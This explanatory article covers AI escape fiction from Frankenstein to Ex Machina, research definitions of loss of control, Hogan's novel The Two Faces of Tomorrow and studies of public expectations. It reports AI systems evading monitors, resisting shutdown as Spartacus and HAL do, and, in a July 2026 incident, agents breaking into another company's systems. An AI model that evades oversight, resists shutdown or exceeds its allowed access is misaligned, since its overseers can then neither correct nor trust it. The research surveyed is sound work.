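# Science Fiction About Escaping AI and Public Expectations of Losing Control

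## What is an AI escape story, and how does it differ from loss of control?

An AI escape story is fiction in which an AI system gets beyond the limits its makers set and they struggle or fail to stop it. Writers have told stories about created beings that escape their makers' control for about two centuries. Since the 1960s the being has often been a computer, confined to a bunker, a spaceship or a locked laboratory until its confinement fails. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*, are probably the best-known examples.

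Researchers and regulators study a risk they call loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a classic trope of science fiction" that has become a concrete scientific problem. The stories and the research are easily confused because they share a vocabulary (escape, shutdown, going rogue) but not a definition. People can lose control of a system that never escapes, and they can quickly regain control of one that does escape in the storyteller's sense.

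The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running programs or using websites, to complete a task. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from the outside world. A sandbox is a set of restrictions rather than a physical box. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists limits on internet access and on which files a program can access as examples.

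Two more terms, "frame" and "narrative template", come from the study of news and storytelling. A frame is a storyline that conveys what an event is about and what matters in it. If a program under test reaches the open internet, one news report might frame the event as a machine rebelling, and another as a company configuring its network badly. A narrative template is a familiar plot, with set roles and turning points, that people use to make sense of new events. The escape story works as a template, so somebody who hears only the first sentence of the news already has a culprit in mind and a fair idea of what comes next.

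### What researchers mean by loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately direct, constrain or stop an AI system, regardless of the system's goals. Published definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that this wording does not rule out regaining that ability.

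Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a second disagreement, over how capable a system must be. Some writers have only superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a capability threshold. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, with human extinction as the model case. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact, but the scheme is useful because it includes small, temporary losses of control, which are seldom depicted in popular fiction.

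Loss of control does not require malice. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could cause it even if somebody solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A merely erratic system would meet that definition, although they leave that case out of their review of the evidence. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, dismissed machines that resent their low status as science fiction. It thought competition was more plausible, since humans need scarce resources to survive and an AI might have other uses for those resources. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The Institute for Security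 and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes this to a model pursuing its goal past the point where its own reasoning had flagged a problem, rather than to malice.

Huang and colleagues calculate a loss-of-control score by multiplying three quantities: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. A model that scored zero on motive would therefore score zero overall. But their definition of motive includes tendencies that are hardly villainous, such as curiosity that strays beyond the assigned task and sycophancy, the habit of seeking people's approval at the expense of the truth. Across 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. However, every case combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion by design, and the researchers counted a failure only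 when the agent both finished the risky task and got past the monitor. The trial therefore cannot show whether control might also fail with no motive at all.

Loss of control does not require consciousness either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that could help a system get out of human control, including deception and situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its surroundings. The report defines these capabilities only by observable outputs and their effects, even though both sound like properties of a mind. A footnote adds that the definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious or have experiences. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and a program can do this without being conscious.

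Loss of control also doesn't require a breakout. The same report separates active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds accidents involving many systems at once, such as automated competition that drains a power grid or a financial market before anyone can step in. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes control that declines through drift and dependency, with no single event marking its loss.

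In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the broadest definition. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. An AI far short of superintelligence could cause this loss through disruption alone, and they say such losses have long been possible. The definition may be too broad to be much help to a regulator deciding which events to investigate, since many ordinary problems at work would count. Still, it separates losing control of a machine from losing control of one's own affairs, which the stories nearly always combine.

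### The stock plot

Escape stories differ in setting and mood, but most of them pass through the same steps.

1. Makers build a machine more capable than anything before it, usually for a respectable purpose such as defence or exploration.
2. They confine it, or believe they have, in a vault, on a ship, behind a rule or a locked door.
3. Something changes. In one version the machine wakes up and acquires wishes of its own. In the other it never wakes, and carries out an instruction in a way nobody intended.
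4. The machine gets past its limits by force, by copying itself or by talking somebody into opening the door.
5. People try to switch it off, and it resists.
6. Somebody pulls the plug, or the machine wins, or a last shot hints that a copy survives.

The fork at step three matters most for any comparison with real systems. The misunderstanding version has a counterpart in research called goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that only approximates what they meant, and the system pursues the approximation. The awakening version has no counterpart in the definitions above, but it is easier to retell. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL breaks down because it is supposed to inform the crew truthfully but has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from them. One-line summaries turn this conflict of instructions into a mutiny. The BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and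 artificial intelligence* (2018) describes the machine as rebelling against its crew, and an obituary of one of the film's advisers in The Independent describes it as developing a mind of its own. These summaries are not exactly wrong, since Kubrick's film leaves HAL's reasons much more obscure than Clarke's book does.

### How the plot formed

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave later stories about machines the theme of the maker's guilt. Victor Frankenstein never confines his creature; he runs away from it, and it turns murderous after people reject it. Shelley also introduced a fear that later writers about computers inherited, that a creation might multiply, which would pose a different order of problem than one creature's violence. Victor agrees to build the creature a mate but tears her apart before she is finished, because the pair might breed.

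Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced factory-made artificial people and the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. They work for everyone, and people grow idle and stop having children. After a scientist makes some of the robots more human, they rise up and kill every person but one. Half of the plot is about people slowly and voluntarily becoming dependent on robots, but later robot films mostly kept the revolt.

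By the 1940s this pattern was stale enough to annoy Isaac Asimov, who called the dread of one's own creation the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, so they would build safeguards into robots too. In his stories, the safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders within that limit, and must protect itself within both. Story after story shows the trouble that these well-meant rules cause. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy obey the first law so thoroughly that they quietly manage humanity for its own good, sidelining their opponents through small deliberate errors. Humans lose control without any machine escaping, which is much closer to the passive loss of control described in current reports than most later fiction is.

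Hipple's *Encounters with Emergent Deities* dates serious forecasting about artificial intelligence to the middle of the twentieth century, and fiction soon moved from robots to computers. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, a computer controls nuclear weapons. In *2001* (1968), the computer has a calm voice, and switching it off is the climax. In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), HARLIE's owners may shut it down because it earns nothing, so it protects itself by drawing up plans for a much larger machine that the company can be persuaded to want. Gerrold also described a program that dials telephone numbers until it finds another computer to copy itself into, and called it a virus.

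Thomas J. Ryan made that idea his whole plot in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), where a student's break-in program spreads from mainframe to mainframe. The program has no robot body and has to get past passwords, so this is the first escape story that looks like something a modern security team would recognise. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), researchers deliberately provoke such a system to learn whether they can still turn it off. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) added laws governing AIs, enforced by a special police force named after the British computing pioneer Alan Turing. One of the AIs gets free by hiring criminals.

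*The Terminator*, released the same year, told a simpler story. Skynet becomes self-aware, perceives humans as a threat and goes to war with them, as Baker (2024) summarises the premise in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*. *Ex Machina* (2014) returned to the locked room, with a robot called Ava, an inventor and a guest who has come to test her. More recent films have continued both strands. The doll in *M3GAN* (2022) kills while following an instruction to protect a child from harm, a nearly pure example of the misunderstanding plot. The "Entity" in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and its 2025 sequel is a program that has ambitions and is loose in the world's networks.

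| Work | What the machine wants | How it gets beyond control | Why people notice late | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | To prevent war, as ordered | The government gives it the missiles and seals it against all interference | Its makers regard the seal as the safety feature | It rules the world |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete the mission | It already runs the ship's doors and life support | The crew trust its perfect record; the first sign is one wrongly diagnosed part | The surviving astronaut disconnects it |
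| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | More computer memory, and to avoid detection, both from its author's own instructions | It copies itself over telephone links | Its author sends a program to kill it and takes the silence for success | It seems to perish, with a hint that it has not |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | To merge with a second AI, which the law forbids | It hires and manipulates people | It works through go-betweens who do not know their employer | It succeeds, and human life goes on much as before |
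| *The Terminator* (1984) | To eliminate humans as a threat | The military has connected it to the weapons | It decides in a microsecond | The heroine destroys one cyborg; the war is still to come |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To leave the house where its maker keeps it | It wins over a visitor, who reprograms the locks | Its maker expects an attempt and learns that it has already happened | It kills its maker and walks away |

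Three of the six stories barely involve an escape. Colossus, HAL and Skynet do their damage with powers that people gave them before the story began. This part of the genre is the closest to current research. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to look first at where a system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because these are easier to judge than its inner tendencies. The stories contain the same warning, but it is easy to miss because it is backstory, covered in the first ten minutes.

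### What drama needs

Audiences follow intentions more easily than causes, so machines in films generally want something and often hate somebody. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, Eden (2016) complains that the "robot uprising" of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* is now confused with the scientific question, so critics attack film plots and believe they have answered the researchers. According to Eden, nearly all the serious work locates the danger in machines' indifference to humans. Eden exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina* from the complaint, as their machines are subtler and more rational.

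Eden's contrast is a little too clean. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself, and researchers take self-preservation seriously. Uuk and colleagues set out the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to gather resources and resist interference, because both are useful. The film adds zeal. A system with only that sort of reason to resist would have no cause to send a killer after one waitress in Los Angeles with such relish, and the audience would have nobody to hate. A malfunction is even harder to turn into a villain, because it has no face or plan, and the person at fault may be someone who skipped a step in a checklist years ago.

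The crisis also has to be fast. A countdown fits a two-hour film far more easily than a decade in which offices hand over one decision after another and no scene marks when taking them back became impractical. Written fiction can portray this gradual loss. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) depicts a society that has forgotten how to live without its apparatus, and Asimov portrayed such a loss through little more than a series of conversations. But neither offers much of a chase, and films have mostly avoided such material.

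Escape stories usually resolve, even if the last shot leaves some doubt, whereas Stix and colleagues expect a problem that doesn't end. They argue that if society gives powerful AI systems enough access and authority, it enters a "state of vulnerability" in which any malfunction could lead to loss of control. Preparedness then means holding off that outcome indefinitely, with monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans. This resembles running a nuclear plant, where success is another year without incident, and it is hard to dramatize. Stories also leave out lesser failures, such as a test agent that wanders off, alarms its supervisors and stops when told to, because they end too soon to sustain a plot.

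### Traffic between authors and researchers

The stories and the science developed together. In 1951 Turing said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. In the same sentence, Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve past them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's 1951 warnings, that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled as a species.

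The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, was more open about the debt to science fiction. In a 1965 paper he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anybody outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post critical of his analysis, reproduces the passage.

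Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001*, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. The evidence does not establish that HAL was based on Good's warning. *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good spent his later career, says only that he advised on scientific issues related to the filming. The Independent adds that Good mostly thought computers a marvellous tool and only occasionally suspected that they might become dangerous.

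Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was another of the film's advisers. He told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, that Kubrick first came to see him about using computer graphics for the ship's screens. After looking at what the laboratories could do, Kubrick decided that human animators were better, and Minsky thought he was right. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have good, well-articulated voices but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. He also recalled that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. Minsky's most visible contribution may have been a pair of mechanical hands for the ship's pod, which he remembered sketching on the back of an envelope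 and which Kubrick built exactly as drawn.

So Minsky helped with the voice and the hardware, but knew next to nothing about the mutiny. This matters when people cite the film's scientific pedigree as a reason to treat HAL's behaviour as a forecast. According to the encyclopedia article *Marvin Minsky*, Clarke's novel credits "Minsky and Good" with the 1980s breakthrough that leads to HAL, and the film's Kaminski, a crewman whom HAL kills in his sleep, is named in Minsky's honour.

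Later, some people worked in both science and fiction. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and a prize-winning science fiction novelist, and according to Eden he helped to popularise the idea of a technological "singularity", a break in history that superhuman intelligence would bring about. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study, drew on interviews with twenty researchers who work in Britain and identified six areas in which literature plays a part in their field. Some are predictable, such as career choice and explaining the work to outsiders, but they also include the focus of research and the way people in the field model the future of technology and society. Twenty interviews cannot measure how strong any of these influences is, and people are not always good judges of what made them choose a problem. The interviews are enough, though, to show that novelists do more than exaggerate facts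 supplied by scientists.

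## What happens in The Two Faces of Tomorrow, and what does it claim about control?

James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is about a safety test. The people responsible for the world's computer network want to know whether they could still switch off a much more capable successor, so they install one on a space station, deliberately interfere with it and watch how it responds. Hogan had spent years selling computers to scientists, and in much of the book his characters argue about what could go wrong and how they might find out in time. Readers can therefore separate the points he argues from the ones he needs for the plot, which is hard to do with a film like *The Terminator*.

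### Hogan's background

Hogan, a Londoner born in 1941, studied engineering at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and worked as a design engineer before moving into sales. Spectrum Literary Agency lists ITT and Honeywell among his employers. He told Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that by the mid-1970s he was at Digital Equipment Corporation, selling real-time systems to physicists, chemists, astronomers and biologists. A real-time system has to respond to events as they happen, so engineers often connect it directly to an instrument or a machine. In Strange Horizons' *James P. Hogan*, a profile based on conversations in 2002, he also mentioned industrial control systems. This work may have led him to imagine a disaster that starts when a computer has direct control of heavy equipment, although he doesn't make that connection in either interview.

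*2001: A Space Odyssey*, the most famous film about a disobedient computer, led Hogan to start writing, but because its ending annoyed him rather than because of its computer. He loved the film's technical detail but couldn't understand the ending, and he complained about it at work until his colleagues bet him that he couldn't write a better story and get it published. He won the bet with *Inherit the Stars* (1977) and moved to the United States the same year. *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* was his fourth novel, and he quit his job to write full-time the year it came out.

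Hogan also knew Marvin Minsky, one of the film's advisers. Truesdale reports that Hogan once described to Minsky a new way of connecting people to virtual reality, and that Minsky exclaimed that it just might work. The idea was for *Realtime Interrupt*, a novel Hogan finished in 1993. The anecdote shows that the two men discussed Hogan's plots, but not that Minsky contributed to *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* fourteen years earlier.

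### The plot

In the middle of the twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN runs much of the business of Earth and its bases on the Moon. Engineers have recently added HESPER, a set of routines that lets the network teach itself. In the prologue, a survey crew on the Moon asks TITAN to clear a ridge for a construction project. TITAN bombards the ridge using a mass driver, a launcher that the lunar bases use to throw ore into space, instead of using earthmoving machines, the obvious choice. The bombardment clears the ground but nearly kills people.

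According to a reader's detailed account of the plot on Daily Kos, the crew had asked only what resources were available. If that is right, TITAN chose a terrible method and also started work on what the crew had meant as an enquiry.

Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who helped to develop this technology, runs a university laboratory where programs learn to act sensibly in a simulated world. Early in the book he assures Laura Fenning, a sceptical reporter, that he and his colleagues have everything under control. Then officials call him to Washington to explain the accident. They can remove HESPER, replace it with something better or give up on further AI altogether. Removing it would be hard because people have come to depend on the network, which the publisher's description on FictionDB's page for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* says is "beginning to be overwhelmed" by a world too complicated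 for humans to manage. Adding more intelligence risks more accidents like the one on the Moon, but stopping would make the bottlenecks worse, and there is only one planet on which to test either choice.

Dyer remembers that biologists once moved their most dangerous research to a space station because a leak on Earth would have done too much harm. He proposes doing the same with computers. In the sample chapter published by Baen Books, he describes the idea to a colleague, Hoestler, as "a lab-scale experiment", and Hoestler gradually realizes that this means a "totally computer-managed micro-planet". Dyer insists that the system there should be much more advanced than TITAN, since the purpose is to preview what TITAN might become.

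The government takes up the plan and puts the military in charge. It picks a nearly finished orbital city with its own factories and room for about 5,000 people, and names the project Janus after the two-faced Roman god. The researchers will either find a safe way to extend AI or confirm that it has to stay at its current level. They jokingly name the computer Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt. Dyer's team gives it a drive to survive, repair drones, machinery that the drones can reach and dismantle, and manufacturing plants that can supply new parts, so it can repair and upgrade itself. Dyer arranges for Fenning to come along as an outside observer, partly for sound reasons and partly because he finds her attractive.

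At first the experiment goes well, and people on Janus find life on a station run by Spartacus rather pleasant. Then the researchers start to disrupt its operations. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the English edition of a comic-book version, calls these interventions "escalating tests", with a shutdown, or the destruction of the station, as the fallback if they go badly. Spartacus perceives the world in a way quite alien to humans and does not understand what keeps interrupting its work. It restores what the researchers have disabled, they try something stronger, and it gradually becomes aware of other actors around it. People start to die, and when the researchers try in earnest to switch Spartacus off, they can't.

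The book ends happily. Spartacus realises that the creatures it has been fighting are thinking beings, and the fighting stops. According to the Daily Kos account, the story presents this outcome as a narrow escape against nearly impossible odds.

### What Hogan argues and what the plot assumes

The lunar accident supports the best-argued claim in the book, that a machine can satisfy a request in a way nobody wanted. Dyer explains this by joking that any problem is easy if there are no constraints on the solution, and that one reliable way to get rid of a cat's fleas is to throw the cat into an incinerator. Like the request in the joke, most requests state a goal and leave out most of what the speaker also cares about, because another person would fill in the rest. A program that searches for the fastest route to the goal will consider methods that no person would, and some of those are fast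 because they ignore what the speaker left unsaid. The accident is the misunderstanding version of the stock plot, and Hogan completes it before the first chapter.

Dyer thinks TITAN's problem is that it lacks common sense. Children learn how the world works by growing up in it, with nervous systems that evolution has shaped for the purpose, and a computer has neither advantage. His laboratory tries to make up for this with simulated experience. Hogan returned to the question of common sense two decades later in his non-fiction book on AI, which Publishers Weekly's *Mind Matters* called an "expert report". Van Cleave (1998), in *Mind Matters*, a review for a libertarian science fiction newsletter, particularly valued the book's discussion of how hard it is to program "common sense" meanings in English.

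This is a convincing explanation of the accident, since anybody with common sense would have checked whether people were standing near the ridge. It is less convincing as a cure, and the rest of the novel is evidence against it. Spartacus learns much better than TITAN does and is far more dangerous. It could discover by watching that the station contains people and that they are fragile, but watching would not by itself make it care about them. Hogan's characters talk as if a machine that understood the world well enough would also behave acceptably in it, but the book never quite argues for this.

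The case for using Janus is ordinary engineering prudence, since a test that might fail badly should be held where the damage can be contained. Hogan argues this openly, and Dyer's precedent of the orbiting biology laboratory is a fair one. But the plan has two problems. First, a failure would spare Earth but endanger the people on the station, who are part of the experiment. Second, a failed shutdown would be stronger evidence than a successful one. If a small crew of specialists with military support can't shut down a computer on one station, nobody should expect to shut down a comparable system that runs a planet. Success on Janus would show much less about Earth, where billions of people would rely on the machine and blowing up the premises would be impossible. Dyer reduces this second problem by making Spartacus more advanced than TITAN, so that a success would at least be against a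 harder system to shut down, but he can't eliminate it.

The researchers provoke Spartacus because, they argue, disruptions will happen in the real world anyway, and a system that can't cope with them isn't fit to run a world. That would justify breaking things at random, as storms and worn bearings do. But each time Spartacus finds a way round an obstacle, the researchers study its defences and design a harder one. Unlike a bridge tested with heavier lorries, Spartacus gets stronger with each test, so by the time they need to switch it off, they have spent the whole experiment training it to resist them. The plot shows how testing can itself cause the conflict. These events are still only the author's choices, but they rest on a mechanism that a reader can check.

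The weakest part of the premise is the drive to survive. SFBook's 1999 review, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, sets out the premise that anything intelligent will probably be self-aware, that self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and that a survival instinct could easily lead a machine to remove threats, such as "humans and their busy fingers". As an account of how AI might develop on its own, every step needs an argument. The Janus experiment doesn't test the early steps, because Dyer's team programs the instinct in. That is a defensible choice for a worst-case test, but it means the war on the station can't show whether an AI would come to want to survive if no one had given it the urge. Some researchers now argue that it might, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, but Hogan doesn't rely on that argument.

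The story also doesn't support the last step as simply as the review suggests. Spartacus has its survival drive from the start, even while it runs the station and everyone is comfortable. The trouble starts when people attack it. Even then it has no grudge, because it is responding to interference and at first doesn't know that people exist. Hogan depicts a survival drive that becomes lethal when someone threatens the machine and the machine has no idea that anybody else matters. That claim is narrower and more plausible than "survival instinct leads to hostility".

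The peace at the end depends almost entirely on assumption. Hogan has Spartacus work out that its opponents have minds and then treat this as a reason to stop. Spartacus learns well enough to make the discovery believable, but the restraint doesn't follow from it, since hunters kill deer while knowing that deer would prefer to live. Perhaps Hogan's temperament supplied the missing step. The Strange Horizons profile describes a "stubbornly optimistic" man whose books rely on faith in intelligent problem-solving. He also said at the same convention that science fiction isn't about predicting what will happen, and that stories about machines are worth telling only if they help us understand human beings. Read that way, the ending is about two parties who stop fighting once each sees what the other is, not about how likely that would be.

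The SFBook reviewer complains that the battle takes over so quickly that the original question goes unanswered. The reviewer is half right, since one lucky result on one station doesn't settle whether AI can safely run the Earth. But the researchers also went to Janus to learn whether they could pull the plug, and they found that they couldn't. On the terms they set themselves, that result points towards freezing AI at its current level. The happy ending leaves this conclusion unaddressed, because the question becomes whether people still need to stop the machine rather than whether they can. A government that had to decide before the last chapter would have had only the failed shutdown as evidence.

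### How far Spartacus gets

Spartacus hardly escapes in the usual sense, because its makers never confine it within Janus. The only real barrier is the station's distance from Earth. Its makers give it control of the whole station on the first day, including the drones and factories, because a system that ran the Earth would have as much control. Like Colossus, HAL and Skynet, Spartacus does its damage with powers that people gave it, though in this case they did so to see what it would do.

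The containment holds, and the fight stays at Janus. The idea that it might spread comes mostly from the marketing. In Dark Horse's description, Spartacus might "take the fight to Earth", and the same phrase appears in the blurb for Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), a reissue that pairs the novel with *Realtime Interrupt*. Both present this as a possibility, but a reader who knew only the back cover could easily think it happens.

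Spartacus gets past the off switch, the one limit its makers had hoped to keep, so they can no longer end the experiment when they choose. That is enough to make the book an escape story, though loss of control describes it better, because for a time nobody on the station can direct or halt Spartacus. In the scheme from Apollo Research this would be a "bounded" case, because people could still contain the machine by destroying the station, though that would be disastrous for anyone on board. Hogan describes a test that goes out of control while its outer boundary still works as designed. Few escape stories make that distinction, because in most of them nothing contains the machine once the first barrier fails.

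### Reception

The novel was respectably received but did not become very famous. It was nominated for the 1980 Locus Award for best science fiction novel, according to Fantastic Fiction's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P* lists the book without discussing it and describes his first series, which begins with *Inherit the Stars*, as his best work. The Libertarian Futurist Society's obituary, *RIP, James P. Hogan* (2010), mentions the novel only in passing. It reports that Hogan won two Prometheus Awards, which libertarian readers give, for other novels.

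Even people sympathetic to Hogan could overlook *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. In an old conversation published as *The Hogan Interview, part 6* (Grossberg, 2023), the interviewer introduces *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) as Hogan's first novel to focus mainly on artificial intelligence, although *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* had come out four years earlier. Hogan didn't correct this, and when asked about favourites he named *The Proteus Operation* and a book for younger readers. His later reputation can't have helped the novel. The Encyclopedia calls his arguments in favour of Holocaust denial "abhorrent", and the society's otherwise affectionate obituary shows clear unease about them.

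Critics who reviewed the novel had mixed feelings. SFBook's reviewer liked the opening and was surprised to like the characters, but found the plot predictable and grew tired of people being amazed whenever the computer made an obvious inference. That is a fair objection to the book as a thriller. It also matters for the thought experiment, because researchers who had built a machine to outdo TITAN should have expected it to make such inferences.

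The book did better in Japan. Gizmodo's *R.I.P. Hard Science Fiction Writer James P. Hogan* credits Hogan with a huge following there and three Seiun Awards, which are voted on by Japanese fans. Yukinobu Hoshino, a prize-winning artist, adapted *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* into a manga, which Dark Horse published in English. In the United States, the blurb for the 2015 reissue compares the book to more famous stories, opening with the claim that Skynet and *The Matrix* "have got nothing on James Hogan". The comparison is odd because the novel's computer bears nobody any ill will.

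## How far do people's expectations of AI come from fiction?

Many of the images people have of AI going wrong come from fiction, but there is much less evidence that fiction determines what they expect to happen. In interviews, people readily bring up *The Terminator* and then explain that they don't really believe it. In the best American survey on the subject, people who watched a lot of science fiction were on average no more hostile to AI than people who watched little. Fear of AI is widespread, so much of it probably has other sources.

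### Sixty students in Budapest

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews in Vicsek and Pinter's *Envisioning AI futures* (2026) with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, when many students had used it or something similar. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded STEM students and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

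In one part of the interviews, students described a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, without being asked how likely either was. In another part, they said what they thought would happen. Vicsek and Pinter use "imagination" for what people can picture happening and "expectation" for what they think is likely. A person can describe a war against robots in some detail without believing that one is coming.

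Students drew mostly on fiction when they described bad futures. Fifty of the 60 referred to science fiction at some point without prompting. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student, when asked to describe a bad future, simply answered, "Like the Matrix!"

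The students described good futures in less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would wash the dishes, but few could name a story in which things went well. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one said it has more potential for drama than a world where everybody is satisfied. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry an "imagination gap". Films had given the students plots, roles and turning points for a disaster but almost nothing comparable for a success, so the good futures they imagined were much like the present with some improvements.

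The films had less influence on what the students expected. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Nearly all the others thought the films start from a real problem and exaggerate it. One student found a little truth in all of them but thought it "terribly amplified". Several added that films need conflict to attract an audience, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

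### A danger for somebody else's century

Many students also dealt with the frightening plots by thinking that something similar might happen, but typically not for 100 to 200 years. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing, which means accepting that a danger could be real but placing it so far in the future that it needs no action now. They link it to psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem remote.

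A distant date can be reasonable, since some dangers are distant, and a student in 2021 had little reason to think that machines were about to take over. The interviewers also asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates. But many students went beyond that range, so the question can't explain all of the distancing. Students were also more relaxed about convenient technology, and commonly thought household robots and similar help were achievable. The same person could therefore have a fairly practical view of AI in the near future and a cinematic view of it in the far future, with little in between. A gradual loss of control through growing dependence would fall between the two.

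### Influence without viewing

People can absorb these plots without watching the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student told the interviewers. Another never watched science fiction but knew about AI takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Surveys that compare fans with everyone else therefore can't assume that people who don't watch are unexposed to the stories.

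How much the stories influenced the students is harder to judge. Eight said that science fiction had not affected their expectations, yet seven of them had brought it up themselves. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that such people may draw on it without noticing. That is possible, but mentioning a story is weak evidence of being influenced by it. Somebody can call a mean employer a Scrooge without having learned about meanness from Dickens. A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI.

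In the first wave of interviews, several students had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant like Siri, and often relied mainly on fiction to think about where AI might go. Students in the second wave talked more about their own use of chatbots and image generators, and about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that using the tools showed that the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what might come next if a chatbot could already converse so fluently. Each wave had a different group of 30 people, so part of the difference between the waves may come from who took part.

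The sample also limits how far the findings can be generalised, since all 60 participants were young, educated and living in a capital city. Vicsek and Pinter warn against treating their numbers as population estimates. They note that young and educated people may fear AI less than others do, but have probably grown up with more dystopian stories. The task also mattered, because asking people to imagine a very negative future with robots is close to asking for a film plot. The interviews therefore show what people draw on when asked to imagine a disaster, but not how often they think of one unprompted.

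### The first thing that comes to mind

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a more neutral question. A nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults were asked for the first thing they thought of when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer about science or technology, and 554 people mentioned robots. About 11% named a fictional portrayal. Thirty-five people, fewer than 2% of the sample, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*. Forty-five mentioned Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

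Five in six of the Budapest students mentioned fiction, compared with about one in nine of the Americans surveyed. The difference in format probably explains part of the gap. The students talked for at least half an hour, whereas the Americans had a single text box, and many typed only a word or two. An answer like "robots" may have come from a film, a factory or a robot vacuum cleaner. The survey therefore probably understates how many people had a fictional machine in mind, but it does show that fiction was not the obvious thing to mention for most of them.

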